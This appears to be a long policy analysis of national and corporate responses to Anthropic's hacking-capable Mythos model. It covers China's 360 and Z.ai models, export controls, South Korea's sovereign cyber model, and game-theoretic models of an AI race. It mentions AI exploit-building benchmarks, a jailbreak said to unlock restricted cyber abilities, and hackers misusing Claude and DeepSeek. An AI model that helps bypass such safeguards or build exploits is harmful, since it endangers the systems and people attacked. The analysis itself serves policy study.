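Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese security company 360 Security Technology and belongs to China's top political advisory body, gave the clearest statement of Madison's reasoning by anyone in the industry. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" at a conference in Beijing on 24 June. He said that it had made finding flaws a hundred times faster and much cheaper. Anthropic had shared it with more than 40 organisations through Glasswing but left China out, so Americans could use it to scan Chinese systems while Chinese companies couldn't examine it. He concluded that such a weapon "cannot be held solely in the hands of others", and that a Chinese version would give the country a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability", like the one nuclear powers have against each other.

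This is close to Madison's claim that an army "ready for the service of ambition or revenge" obliges even peaceful nations to take "corresponding precautions". Both men argued from what the other side could do, without needing to show that it planned to do it. But Zhou insisted on matching the weapon itself, while Madison left the form of the precaution open. Zhou also went beyond Madison's defence of nations that only wanted to be left alone, describing flaw-finding AI as a strategic asset that could provide an offensive advantage as well as protect critical infrastructure, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

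His complaint about exclusion fills part of the gap in Madison's argument, because a country can't buy access to a model that its rival won't sell. Zhou called the result "one-way transparency". But the Chinese needed a good tool for scanning their own software, not necessarily a weapon. Z.ai had published such a tool eight days before the speech, and anyone could download it.

### What 360 had before April

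Zhou presented two systems at the same conference. Tulongfeng, which he called "China's version of Mythos", looks for flaws, and Yitianzhen automates defence. He admitted that Chinese models were still 20% to 30% behind in basic ability, but said that China had to act before they caught up. 360 therefore combined a weaker model with security expertise, databases of known flaws and automated tools. Zhou compared Mythos to a genius hacker and his own system to a professional team.

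The company said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or 3%. The rest may also be real, since confirmation takes time, but Reuters, whose report AsiaOne carried, could not verify any of the figures. A count of flaws also doesn't show whether the system can turn them into attacks, the ability that had worried Anthropic about Mythos.

Zhou's speech easily passes the test of stated reasons, and 11 weeks is enough time to build tools around an existing model. The case for imitation is weaker on the third test, because 360 was already using AI to find software flaws, and Mythos seems to have changed how the company described this work more than the work itself. In April, Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) described a report by Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, based on the company's recent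 announcements in Chinese. 360 said in them that its AI agent had found close to 1,000 previously unknown flaws. It had announced tools for building exploits earlier in the year.

The newsletter Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a "Chinese Mythos"* (2026) describes a speech in which Zhou moved from the American threat to China's need for its own system and then to his company's solution. He therefore also had a commercial motive to exaggerate the danger, though his argument could still be right.

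Other Chinese institutions took different precautions. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) reports an alliance between eight universities and companies including Huawei and Alibaba to train security specialists. It also reports a new range for practising cyberattack and defence. Work on an alliance that large probably began before April, so it is hard to attribute the alliance to Mythos.

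### A claim can deter without being true

If Zhou mainly wanted deterrence, it was enough for American planners to think that Tulongfeng might equal Mythos, whether or not it did. Suppose the United States would gain 10 from a cyber operation against China and lose 50 if China retaliated with a Mythos-level tool. The operation stops being worthwhile once planners think there is more than a one-in-five chance that the tool exists, because 0.2 × 50 = 10. A claim that planners think is probably false could therefore still deter them. The claim is also hard to disprove, because even a company with such a tool would have a reason to keep its best exploits secret, since they would be patched once revealed.

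This example favors Zhou. China already had dormant access to American infrastructure, so one more tool may have added little to what planners feared. A false claim also doesn't reduce one-way transparency, because only a working tool can find the flaws in Chinese systems. The belief that deters one American official may also lead another to ask for a larger budget. Benincasa thought that even if 360 had overstated some of its results, the underlying capability was maturing, and Chinese law requires researchers to report the flaws they find to security agencies, which can use them. On that view, a planner would be unwise to dismiss the claim.

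### Did GLM-5.2 equal Mythos?

In late June, several headlines announced that a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had caught up with Mythos at finding flaws. *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) reported that the news had worried American lawmakers. The claim did not come from the model's developer, Z.ai. CAISI notes that Z.ai published no cyber scores for GLM-5.2 and compared it only with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, on coding.

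The idea came from outside researchers and the press. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, traces it to tests by the security company Semgrep and to reporting in *The Wall Street Journal*. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) makes a more modest claim, that Semgrep and a second company, Graphistry, found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at detecting flaws and investigating incidents. It names Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were both on public sale.

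The headlines left out how far GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview in CAISI's figures. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 on ExploitBench against Mythos Preview's 57.2, and solved 39.3% of the hacking puzzles against 65.6%. A model can be good at spotting flaws but poor at exploiting them, and eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) rightly concluded that the evidence supported a narrow claim about assisted analysis, not broad parity. Still, without Z.ai having to make it, the claim of broad parity alarmed people before anyone had checked it.

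Graphistry's researchers also suspected that Z.ai had distilled GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If they were right, GLM-5.2 was literally a copy, but of two public models rather than Mythos. Z.ai would have had the same reasons to make it even if Anthropic had never built Mythos.

### GLM-5.3 came closest to matching both

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai also opened a disclosure site, claimed to have found more than 2,400 flaws, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Glasswing also had selected partners, a public list of findings and help for open-source maintainers.

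This time there was independent evidence of the capability. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, gives Anthropic's results: GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.3 did less well in Irregular's tests. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, it completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. By then, a model could match Mythos Preview and still be behind the best American model.

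Z.ai presented the skill as a by-product, writing on its model card for GLM-5.3 that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". This is half right. Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* concludes that the surprise was how much better it became at exploiting them. Its ExploitBench score more than doubled, from 24.4 to 54.4 in Z.ai's tests. (CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4, so Z.ai's scoring doesn't seem to have been wildly generous.)

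That makes GLM-5.3 the best candidate for a case of a Chinese developer changing course. In June Z.ai published no cyber scores. Two months later it had trained a model for cyber skill, compared it with American models on three cyber tests and set up a partner programme. Mythos may have caused this, but so may the June headlines, which had given Z.ai a reputation for cyber skill that it hadn't sought but could now profit from. Z.ai said that an open world needed "an open shield", but did not say that it was responding to Anthropic.

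Z.ai copied the restriction only briefly. Anthropic and OpenAI make organisations register to use their most capable cyber models, while Z.ai acknowledged that after two weeks it would have no control over how people changed or used GLM-5.3. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Z.ai also took down its public list of flaws and now says it will publish findings through state databases. This removed one of the few signs rivals abroad had that Z.ai was using the model for defence.

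### Joining a race without wanting to

Chinese technologists at first showed Anthropic slightly grudging respect and little hostility, according to *Claude Mythos*, ChinaTalk's collection of reactions from April. Few doubted the model's abilities, and one Chinese technology outlet defended the decision to withhold it. Founder Park, which writes for entrepreneurs, more cynically suggested that Anthropic could make its money by charging "protection money" to companies it approved of. It also feared that Chinese developers would be unable to follow, because they could neither distil the best models nor learn how they worked if those models stayed private. Anthropic put a model of the same class on public sale nine weeks later, so that prediction was never properly tested.

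The mood was angrier by September. On the 13th Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post about his work on kernels, the low-level programs that make a model run efficiently on chips. He expected AI to write kernels as well as he could within six months or a year. If he slacked off, or even sabotaged his own company's training, he argued, other companies' models would still improve and end his career. He wrote, in ChinaTalk's translation, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too".

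Liu's reasoning differs from Madison's. A nation that raises an army because its neighbour has one hopes to be safer as a result. Liu expected to lose his place whether or not he took part, but thought that stopping alone would achieve nothing. He also had a reason Madison would have recognised, which was distrust. He thought that Anthropic's permanent control of the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He wanted to prevent this by making powerful AI cheap and open to everyone, which was why he had stayed at DeepSeek.

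Comments under the post and on Chinese technology forums were overwhelmingly supportive. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it. The post is limited evidence about imitation because Liu was one employee describing his own motives and did not mention Mythos. But companies seldom explain why they compete, and his account suggests that some people building these models feel pushed by rivals even when no particular release has changed their plans.

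### Chinese developers remove some of the capability

Several Chinese models released in November were deliberately made worse at hacking than those released in August, so their developers were not simply matching whatever the leader had. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the offensive abilities of their new models and improved the defensive ones. Tencent removed cyber functions from Hy4 before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba did not release the weights of its latest Qwen model, although earlier Qwen models had been among the most downloaded in the world.

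The most likely reason is that the month before, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure. The developers also had reputations to protect, since the security company CrowdStrike had just reported that hackers were using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' cyber abilities would soon make real harm possible.

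This was a change of course away from matching in what the companies released. Tencent could still have a version of Hy4, ready for its own use, that includes the functions it removed from the released one.

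## What governments did after Claude Mythos Preview

China's proposed export controls were one of several government responses to the new cyber-capable models. Like a company, a government can build a model, buy access to one or harden its systems, but it can also decide by law who else gets the technology. The table shows the main responses up to early December 2026, along with related policies that predate Mythos Preview.

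| Government | Response after April 2026 | Type | Already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, then relented | Restricting exports | Export controls on chips |
| China | Named two American models as threats and proposed controls on its own | Restricting exports | Rules for AI services |
| South Korea | Promised a national cyber model, then a frontier model | Matching in kind | National model project, from 2025 |
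| India | Tried out Mythos and asked Indian developers for similar abilities | Buying access, with some matching | IndiaAI Mission, from 2024 |
| Japan | Ruling party advised against competing with the largest models | Declining to match | Cyberdefence law of May 2025 |
| Britain and its intelligence partners | Warned organisations to prepare | Hardening | AISI, from 2023 |
| European Union | Its cybersecurity agency joined Glasswing | Buying access | Public AI supercomputers |

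### Washington suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5* calls it the first known American use of export control powers of this kind.

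The government feared that a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, might give users of Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had found the jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had turned up only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, were just as capable. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government's letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders had little to compare with the company's account.

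Later in June the Commerce Department let some approved organisations use Mythos again, and on the 30th it lifted the controls. Anthropic planned to restore access the next day (Moon, 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). But a week later Mythos 5 was still available only to some "trusted" American organisations. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners.

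The government of the country that had the capability acted first, to stop it from spreading, whereas Madison described how neighbours react to the holder of an army. Because the order covered all foreign nationals, it shut out users in allied countries as well as in China.

### Beijing's warnings and export controls

On 13 September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber in an article for the journal of the country's internet regulator. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports his argument that AI was making it much more efficient to find flaws and develop malicious software, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. Chen gave no example of an attack, and he listed cyber conflict only second among six risks, after AI's effect on political security. In his title he called for a security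 barrier and the orderly development of AI, whereas Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, had called for a Chinese equivalent of Mythos.

In July, two people told Reuters that Chinese authorities feared Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) described the same fear in August.

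But the government's most concrete steps concerned China's own models. In June and early July, the commerce ministry held talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. In October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), the thresholds for models include 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, two trillion parameters, and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Foreigners could still use the models through websites, apps and APIs.

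Under such rules, foreigners could use the best Chinese models through a website but might no longer be able to download them. A government that has downloaded an open model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides later, while one that relies on a website can lose access at any time, as a Glasswing partner can. Beijing does not seem to want to end open releases altogether. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to a state-affiliated account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

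Beijing and Washington each seem to have decided independently that powerful models were assets they should control. The talks began at around the time of the American order, which suggests that Beijing might have copied Washington, but China was already moving in this direction. In April it ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company, and in May a group of Chinese legal experts proposed barring the most sensitive models from public release or keeping them in the country. Fear of Mythos doesn't explain the policy well either, because keeping Chinese models at home doesn't stop an American model from finding flaws in Chinese systems.

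It is harder to tell whether the Chinese state is building a cyber-capable model of its own, because it would have good reason to hide one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes a guess by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, who thought it quite possible that the Chinese "have things privately that are really, really good". In July, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* outlined three scenarios for a Chinese model as capable as Mythos. The developer might publish it, the state might give ministries and trusted companies access first, or the model might stay secret. In the second, the Ministry of State Security used its exclusive access to look for exploits to use overseas.

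Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 was the closest to a fully open one, with selected partners getting the model two weeks before the weights became public. Any Chinese ministry with enough computers could then run it, so the state could acquire much of Mythos Preview's capability without a programme of its own.

### South Korea and the fear of losing a supplier

South Korea is the clearest case of a government that set out to match the capability. On 16 July its science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, promised a national cybersecurity model by the end of the year. The Korea Times' *Korea to launch sovereign AI for cybersecurity this year* (2026) reports that the government planned to train an existing Korean model on security data. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) links the plan to the American clampdown, which had shown the risk of relying on foreign technology for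 national cyber defence. Washington had lifted its controls more than two weeks before Bae spoke, but the worry evidently remained.

Four days later Bae described the model as part of an effort to depend less on foreign providers. He said that the United States had moved towards closed models and that China might do the same (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*). He expected governments to seek more control over frontier models, which he called "almost like nuclear weapons".

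Bae feared that others would use AI to attack South Korea, though nobody in this account feared an attack by the United States. Bae's fear was reasonable, because groups linked to China had used Claude against foreign governments and critical infrastructure in 2025, as Csernatoni and Pawlak describe. South Korea wanted better defences because of this danger, but it could have rented a model for that purpose. It decided to build one because it feared losing its supplier.

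South Korea's problem was that an ally might stop helping, which Madison's argument doesn't cover. He describes neighbours arming against the holder of an army because it might attack them. French nuclear weapons are a closer precedent, since Charles de Gaulle defended them partly by arguing that the United States might not risk its own cities to protect French ones.

The two motives call for opposite policies from a holder that wants to keep others from matching its capability. Rivals who fear an attack may be reassured if the holder limits its capability or shows that it is used only for defence. Allies who fear losing access want guaranteed supply, and tighter restrictions give them more reason to build their own. Washington issued the June order to keep a capability from spreading, but the order gave an ally a reason to acquire it.

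### How far South Korea changed course

South Korea was building general-purpose models before Mythos existed. In 2025 it launched a national model project that aimed for about 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. By January 2026, LG's K-Exaone ranked seventh worldwide among open models, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *LG AI Research discloses details of K-Exaone* (2026) reports. If the government had only continued this project after Mythos, its response would be weak evidence of imitation.

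In July Bae said that a model comparable to Mythos would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, whereas each Korean developer was getting support worth roughly 500 to 735 of them. His ministry was still trying to persuade others in the government to pay. In early October the Korean government announced a separate frontier project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment, of which 3.9 trillion would pay for the 10,000 chips and the rest for training data. Participating companies would have to match the government's money.

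The deputy science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said the government and Korean companies agreed that competition had entered a completely different phase since Mythos appeared in April (The Korea Times, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, 2026). Bae gave cybersecurity threats as one reason for the project (The Korea Times, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, 2026).

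The frontier project passes all three tests for imitation. It came six months after Mythos, officials gave Mythos as a reason, and they changed their plans and budget. No developer's response to Mythos passes the tests as clearly. The officials were also asking for a lot of money, which gave them a motive to emphasize a foreign threat, but their July and October statements show that the amount the government was prepared to spend did change.

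The smaller cyber model may not arrive on time. On 3 September the ministry chose a consortium of 32 companies and institutions led by Naver Cloud, part of the Korean internet company Naver. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the consortium will train two models, one for defence and one focused on offensive capabilities. The government planned to provide up to 256 chips for ten months, which would take the work into the summer of 2027. *보안 특화모델 참여 보안기업들 "역할 아직 분배 안해"* (김, 2026) reports that the midterm review was five months away and that the security companies involved had not yet divided up the work.

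At the start of December there was still no news of a finished model. An early version could reach public agencies before the end of the year, roughly as Bae promised on 20 July. The public AI service the government planned to launch on 15 December is a different product, with a chatbot for questions about taxes and certificates. CNA's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* reports that President Lee Jae Myung cited a breach involving Claude Mythos when he argued that Koreans should manage their own data. Control over data is thus another motive for building AI at home, and would remain one even if foreign supply were perfectly reliable.

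Naver contributed 4,000 of its own chips, worth about 200 billion won, which was far more computing than the state provided. The company said Korea needs a model it can use in a national crisis without relying on foreign ones (장, 2026, *2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현*). Kim Seung-joo, a professor at Korea University, asked whether the aim was to use a domestic base model or to build cyber AI that could compete with the world's best (박, 2026, *K-시큐리티 살릴 보안 AI…'성능' 입증이 관건*). A country that mainly fears losing its supplier should insist on a domestic model even if it is somewhat weaker, while one that mainly fears attackers should start from the best base model it can get.

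### What a fallback is worth

The earlier example of 1,000 unknown flaws shows how much a weaker domestic model can help. Suppose attackers find 90% of the flaws, while a country's defenders find 90% with a rented frontier model, 60% with a domestic one, and 10% with neither. Suppose also that the defenders patch every flaw they find. The table gives the average number of flaws left open to attack.

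| Defenders' choice | Rented model always available | Missing 5% of the time | Missing half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent only | 90 | 126 | 450 |
| Domestic model only | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Rent, with the domestic model as a fallback | 90 | 104 | 225 |

An interruption of nearly three weeks once a year, like the one in June, would make the rented model unavailable about 5% of the time. Renting would still be much better than relying on the domestic model alone, which is the better choice only if the rented model is unavailable more than 37.5% of the time. A fallback would reduce the average number of open flaws only from 126 to 104, but during the interruption it would reduce the number from 810 to 360.

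The calculation exaggerates the harm of a short interruption, because flaws that defenders have already patched stay patched. But a supplier may be most likely to withdraw its model during an international crisis, when attacks are also most likely. For a government worried about this, the 810 matters more than the average.

This is a better argument for building a modest domestic model than for spending heavily to match frontier models. A downloaded open model could also serve as a fallback at far lower cost, and nobody could withdraw it. But it would become outdated if China stopped releasing new ones, as Bae feared, and a government may be unwilling to run a Chinese model on sensitive systems.

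### Japan and India

Japan faced the same American order as South Korea but responded differently. In May, before the order, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party argued in a white paper that Japan should concentrate on its strengths instead of building an entire AI system at home. Taira Masaaki, a former cybersecurity minister who helped lead work on the paper, still held this view after the suspension. He told Takenaka in the interview *Japan Shifts to Proactive Cyberdefense* that Japanese companies had almost no chance of competing directly with the largest models, such as Google's Gemini. He preferred to spend on AI for robots and on models for particular fields, such as medicine.

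Taira took the risk to supply seriously. He said an oil importer can manage for a few months if a blockade closes the Strait of Hormuz, but access to Fable 5 stops as soon as Washington orders it. He therefore made an exception for national security, where he wanted a Japanese counterpart to Palantir, an American company whose software helps armed forces analyse data. In terms of the six premises, Japan declined to match because it doubted that it could build the same capability, even though it accepted that it might need one.

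Japan had also strengthened its defences before Mythos. A May 2025 law allows its police and armed forces to break into a hostile server anywhere in the world and disable it before an attack. Taira justified the law by citing Russia's hacking of Ukrainian railways and a 2023 attack that stopped work at the port of Nagoya. No AI model prompted the law, which arose from an older contest between states.

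Another way to protect supply is to use several suppliers. Tokyo's Sakana AI offers Fugu Ultra, a system that switches between publicly available models. The company says the system matches Mythos and avoids the risk of export controls. If two suppliers were each unavailable 5% of the time, and their outages were independent, both would be unavailable only 0.25% of the time. But outages at American suppliers aren't independent, because the suppliers are subject to the same government, which restricted Anthropic's models and asked for limits on OpenAI's in the same month. Diversification works much better if some of the models are open or come from another country.

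India is both buying and developing AI cyber capabilities. By the autumn, its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, had access to Claude Mythos and was running small, controlled experiments to find flaws, according to Outlook Business. The government also asked two domestic developers, Sarvam AI and BharatGen, to build cyber capabilities comparable to Mythos's. Both already belonged to the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme to develop Indian models, so the request redirected existing work. While waiting for access to Mythos, CERT-In had been scanning code with a mix of open and Indian models.

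The gap between Indian and frontier models is large. BharatGen's Param 2 has 17 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the two-trillion-parameter threshold in China's draft controls. Abhishek Upperwal, the founder of the Indian company Soket AI Labs, thinks Indian models could at first achieve 60–70% of what frontier systems can do in cybersecurity, but he is forecasting for his own industry and doesn't say how to measure this. His company plans to find flaws first and write patches later, which is sensible for a fallback but would add to the backlog of unpatched flaws.

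Upperwal's reasons closely resemble South Korea's. He argued that even after India gets access, a foreign supplier could withdraw its model or delay a better one. Indian banks may also want to keep their source code in their own data centres instead of sending it to a foreign company.

### Europe and the Five Eyes

The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned in June that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close, saying "The timeline is not years, it is months." The bulletin told company boards to make sure their defences would work in a real incident, and to use AI deliberately to strengthen them. Britain's NCSC later also advised hardening systems. The other four governments could also hope to benefit from American models, though the June order had barred their citizens too.

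Europe has sought access as well. The EU's cybersecurity agency was using Mythos through Glasswing, and Park reports that Britain, Canada and countries across the EU were investing in domestic models and computing to rely less on foreign suppliers. Much of this effort began before Mythos and serves purposes beyond security. In June, for example, the Italian company Domyn announced a frontier open model advertised as supporting all 24 official EU languages, which a European company had reason to build regardless of Mythos's hacking ability.

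The idea of reducing dependence also predates the June order. In February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the London think tank Chatham House published *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026). It sets out four strategies for middle powers: specialising in one part of the AI supply chain, aligning with a superpower, pooling their efforts, or combining several suppliers. The suspension strengthened the case for these strategies.

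### Can smaller states match at all?

South Korea is a demanding test because few smaller states have comparable resources. It has large technology companies, several developers with their own models and a government willing to spend billions. In November, LG reported that its K-EXAONE 2.5 scored 74.6 on a test of office automation, against 74.9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 71.6 for GLM-5.3, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026). But LG ran the tests itself, and skill at office tasks is weak evidence of skill at finding flaws.

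The frontier project's stated goal is to compete with the leading Chinese open models. If it succeeds and those models stay 6 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, South Korea will have paid $3.5 billion for roughly the capability that anyone can download, though it would gain security of supply and control over its data. Under the Gordon–Loeb formula, the best level of spending on protection never exceeds 37% of the expected loss, so the sum would be justified as protection only if South Korea expected AI-assisted attacks to cost it more than $9 billion over the model's useful life. The government also expects to sell services and share in the profits, so defence doesn't have to justify the whole cost.

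Even then, South Korea would depend on American chips. This dependence is less immediate than dependence on a rented model, because Washington can block the next shipment but cannot easily take back chips already running in Korean data centres. Taira compares the chips to stored oil. They last longer than oil, but a country has to keep buying them to keep up with new models.

Most smaller states cannot match the best models, but they can still take Madison's "corresponding precautions". A rented model counts as one if it reduces the chance of a successful attack and is available when the attack comes. CERT-In could use Mythos to reduce that chance, but after June nobody can be sure the model would be available when needed. Renting a model is therefore an adequate defence only if the country also has a fallback, such as an open model already running on its own machines.

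Pooling was Madison's own remedy for states too weak to defend themselves alone. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that earlier cyber crises showed that middle powers are stronger together, and Hague (2026) recommends new networks of cooperation alongside more sovereign power. Ten countries could fund a frontier project for about $350 million each. They would have to agree on who may use the model first in a crisis and who can switch it off. If one member controlled the computers, the other nine could be in South Korea's position after the June order, with an ally able to cut them off.

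Sharing patches is easier, because once Mozilla fixes a flaw that Mythos found in Firefox, users in Seoul and San Francisco can both install the patch. Shared patches don't help with software that only one country uses, such as a tax agency's own system. The owner of that software needs a model to scan the code and may not want to send the code abroad. A modest model on domestic machines can be worth having for this job, even when the country has reliable access to a better foreign one.

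## When rivals who copy one another can hold back

Most responses to Mythos Preview added capability or strengthened defences. But rivals who watch each other closely enough to copy a build-up could also copy restraint. Under conditional restraint, each rival holds back as long as the others do, for instance by training new models more slowly until safety work catches up. Whether this can last depends on what a developer or state would gain by racing while the others wait.

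### Three games

Suppose we and one rival each choose to hold back or race, without knowing what the other will do. Game theorists describe this choice with three simple games. The table gives our payoffs, and the rival's are the same with the roles swapped.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| We race, the rival holds back | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
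| Both race | 1 | 1 | −5 |
| We hold back, the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each rival scores higher by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only together but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. The game differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the payoff for racing alone, which is 2 instead of 5. We want to hold back if the rival does and race if it races. With these payoffs, we should hold back if we think there is at least an even chance that the rival will too.

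In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The payoffs change so that both sides lose 5 if both race. Each side then wants to do the opposite of the other, and if one side convinces its rival that it will never stop racing, the rival holds back. Chicken is the only one of the three games in which a rival's build-up is a reason not to match it.

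People who disagree about restraint in AI often disagree about which of these games they are in. Donald Trump's reasoning is that of the prisoner's dilemma. He has rejected calls to slow down because he thinks China could then get ahead, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). OpenAI's reasoning in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, is closer to the stag hunt. The company complained that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and asked for shared ones.

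A company might call for common standards in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, so its words alone can't show which game it is playing. In a stag hunt, it asks for standards because it would hold back if it trusted its rivals to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, it might ask for them because it wants its rivals to hold back, even if it means to race. Companies have a particular reason to be in a prisoner's dilemma. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) point out in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that a firm that deploys AI agents without checking them keeps the profit, while everyone shares the risk.

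### What decides the game in RAND's model

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when each game applies to two countries developing AGI. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or speeds up by taking resources away from reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If only one speeds up, the other has a chance x, below one half, of coming first. If either speeds up, both suffer harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

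Speeding up against a careful rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game with the same structure as the stag hunt.

For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be one quarter, so that the gain from racing is 20. If c is 10, a country gets 70 by racing alone, 60 if both are careful, 50 if both race and 30 if it alone is careful, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If c rises to 30 because the countries expect haste to have worse consequences, and nothing else changes, a country gets only 50 by racing alone. That is less than the 60 it gets if both are careful, so the game becomes a stag hunt.

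The model also implies how much a country must trust its rival before holding back. In this example, it should hold back if it sees at least a 20/c chance that its rival will too. A cost of 30 requires 67% confidence in the rival, and a cost of 100 requires only 20%. Fear of an accident can therefore partly make up for a lack of trust.

Abraham and her co-authors consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, because in their model it can arise only under odd conditions, such as racing being good for the world. But this result depends on their assumption that c is the same whether one country races or both do, so that joining a rival's race adds no danger. They acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer made catastrophe more likely. Suppose c is 10 with one racer and 50 with two. Each country then gets 10 if both race, but a country that stays careful while its rival races gets 30, so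 the game is chicken. It is plausible that a second racer adds danger, because a country with a reckless rival close behind has less time to correct its own mistakes.

They also let the competition run over many rounds, with a fixed chance in each round that somebody develops AGI. Until then, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI. In an example where c is 10, racing alone brings a net gain of 10 when AGI arrives, and each country has to commit to one policy throughout. If the chance of AGI is 10% a year, restraint is stable only if careful development earns at least 1.1 more each year than racing alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 10 more each year. As AGI seems to get closer, the yearly returns matter less, so restraint becomes harder to sustain at the time when it might be most useful.

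### The case that self-interest favours a pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) challenge the view that pausing is always against a state's interest. In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work) or to pause and make it as safe as possible. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with no chance if it wins after pausing. They measure the harm of a catastrophe as a multiple of the value of a safe victory.

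The next table, calculated from their formulas, shows how high that cost must be before a state prefers to pause. In the last two rows, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

| State's position | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals, winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, loser still gets 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
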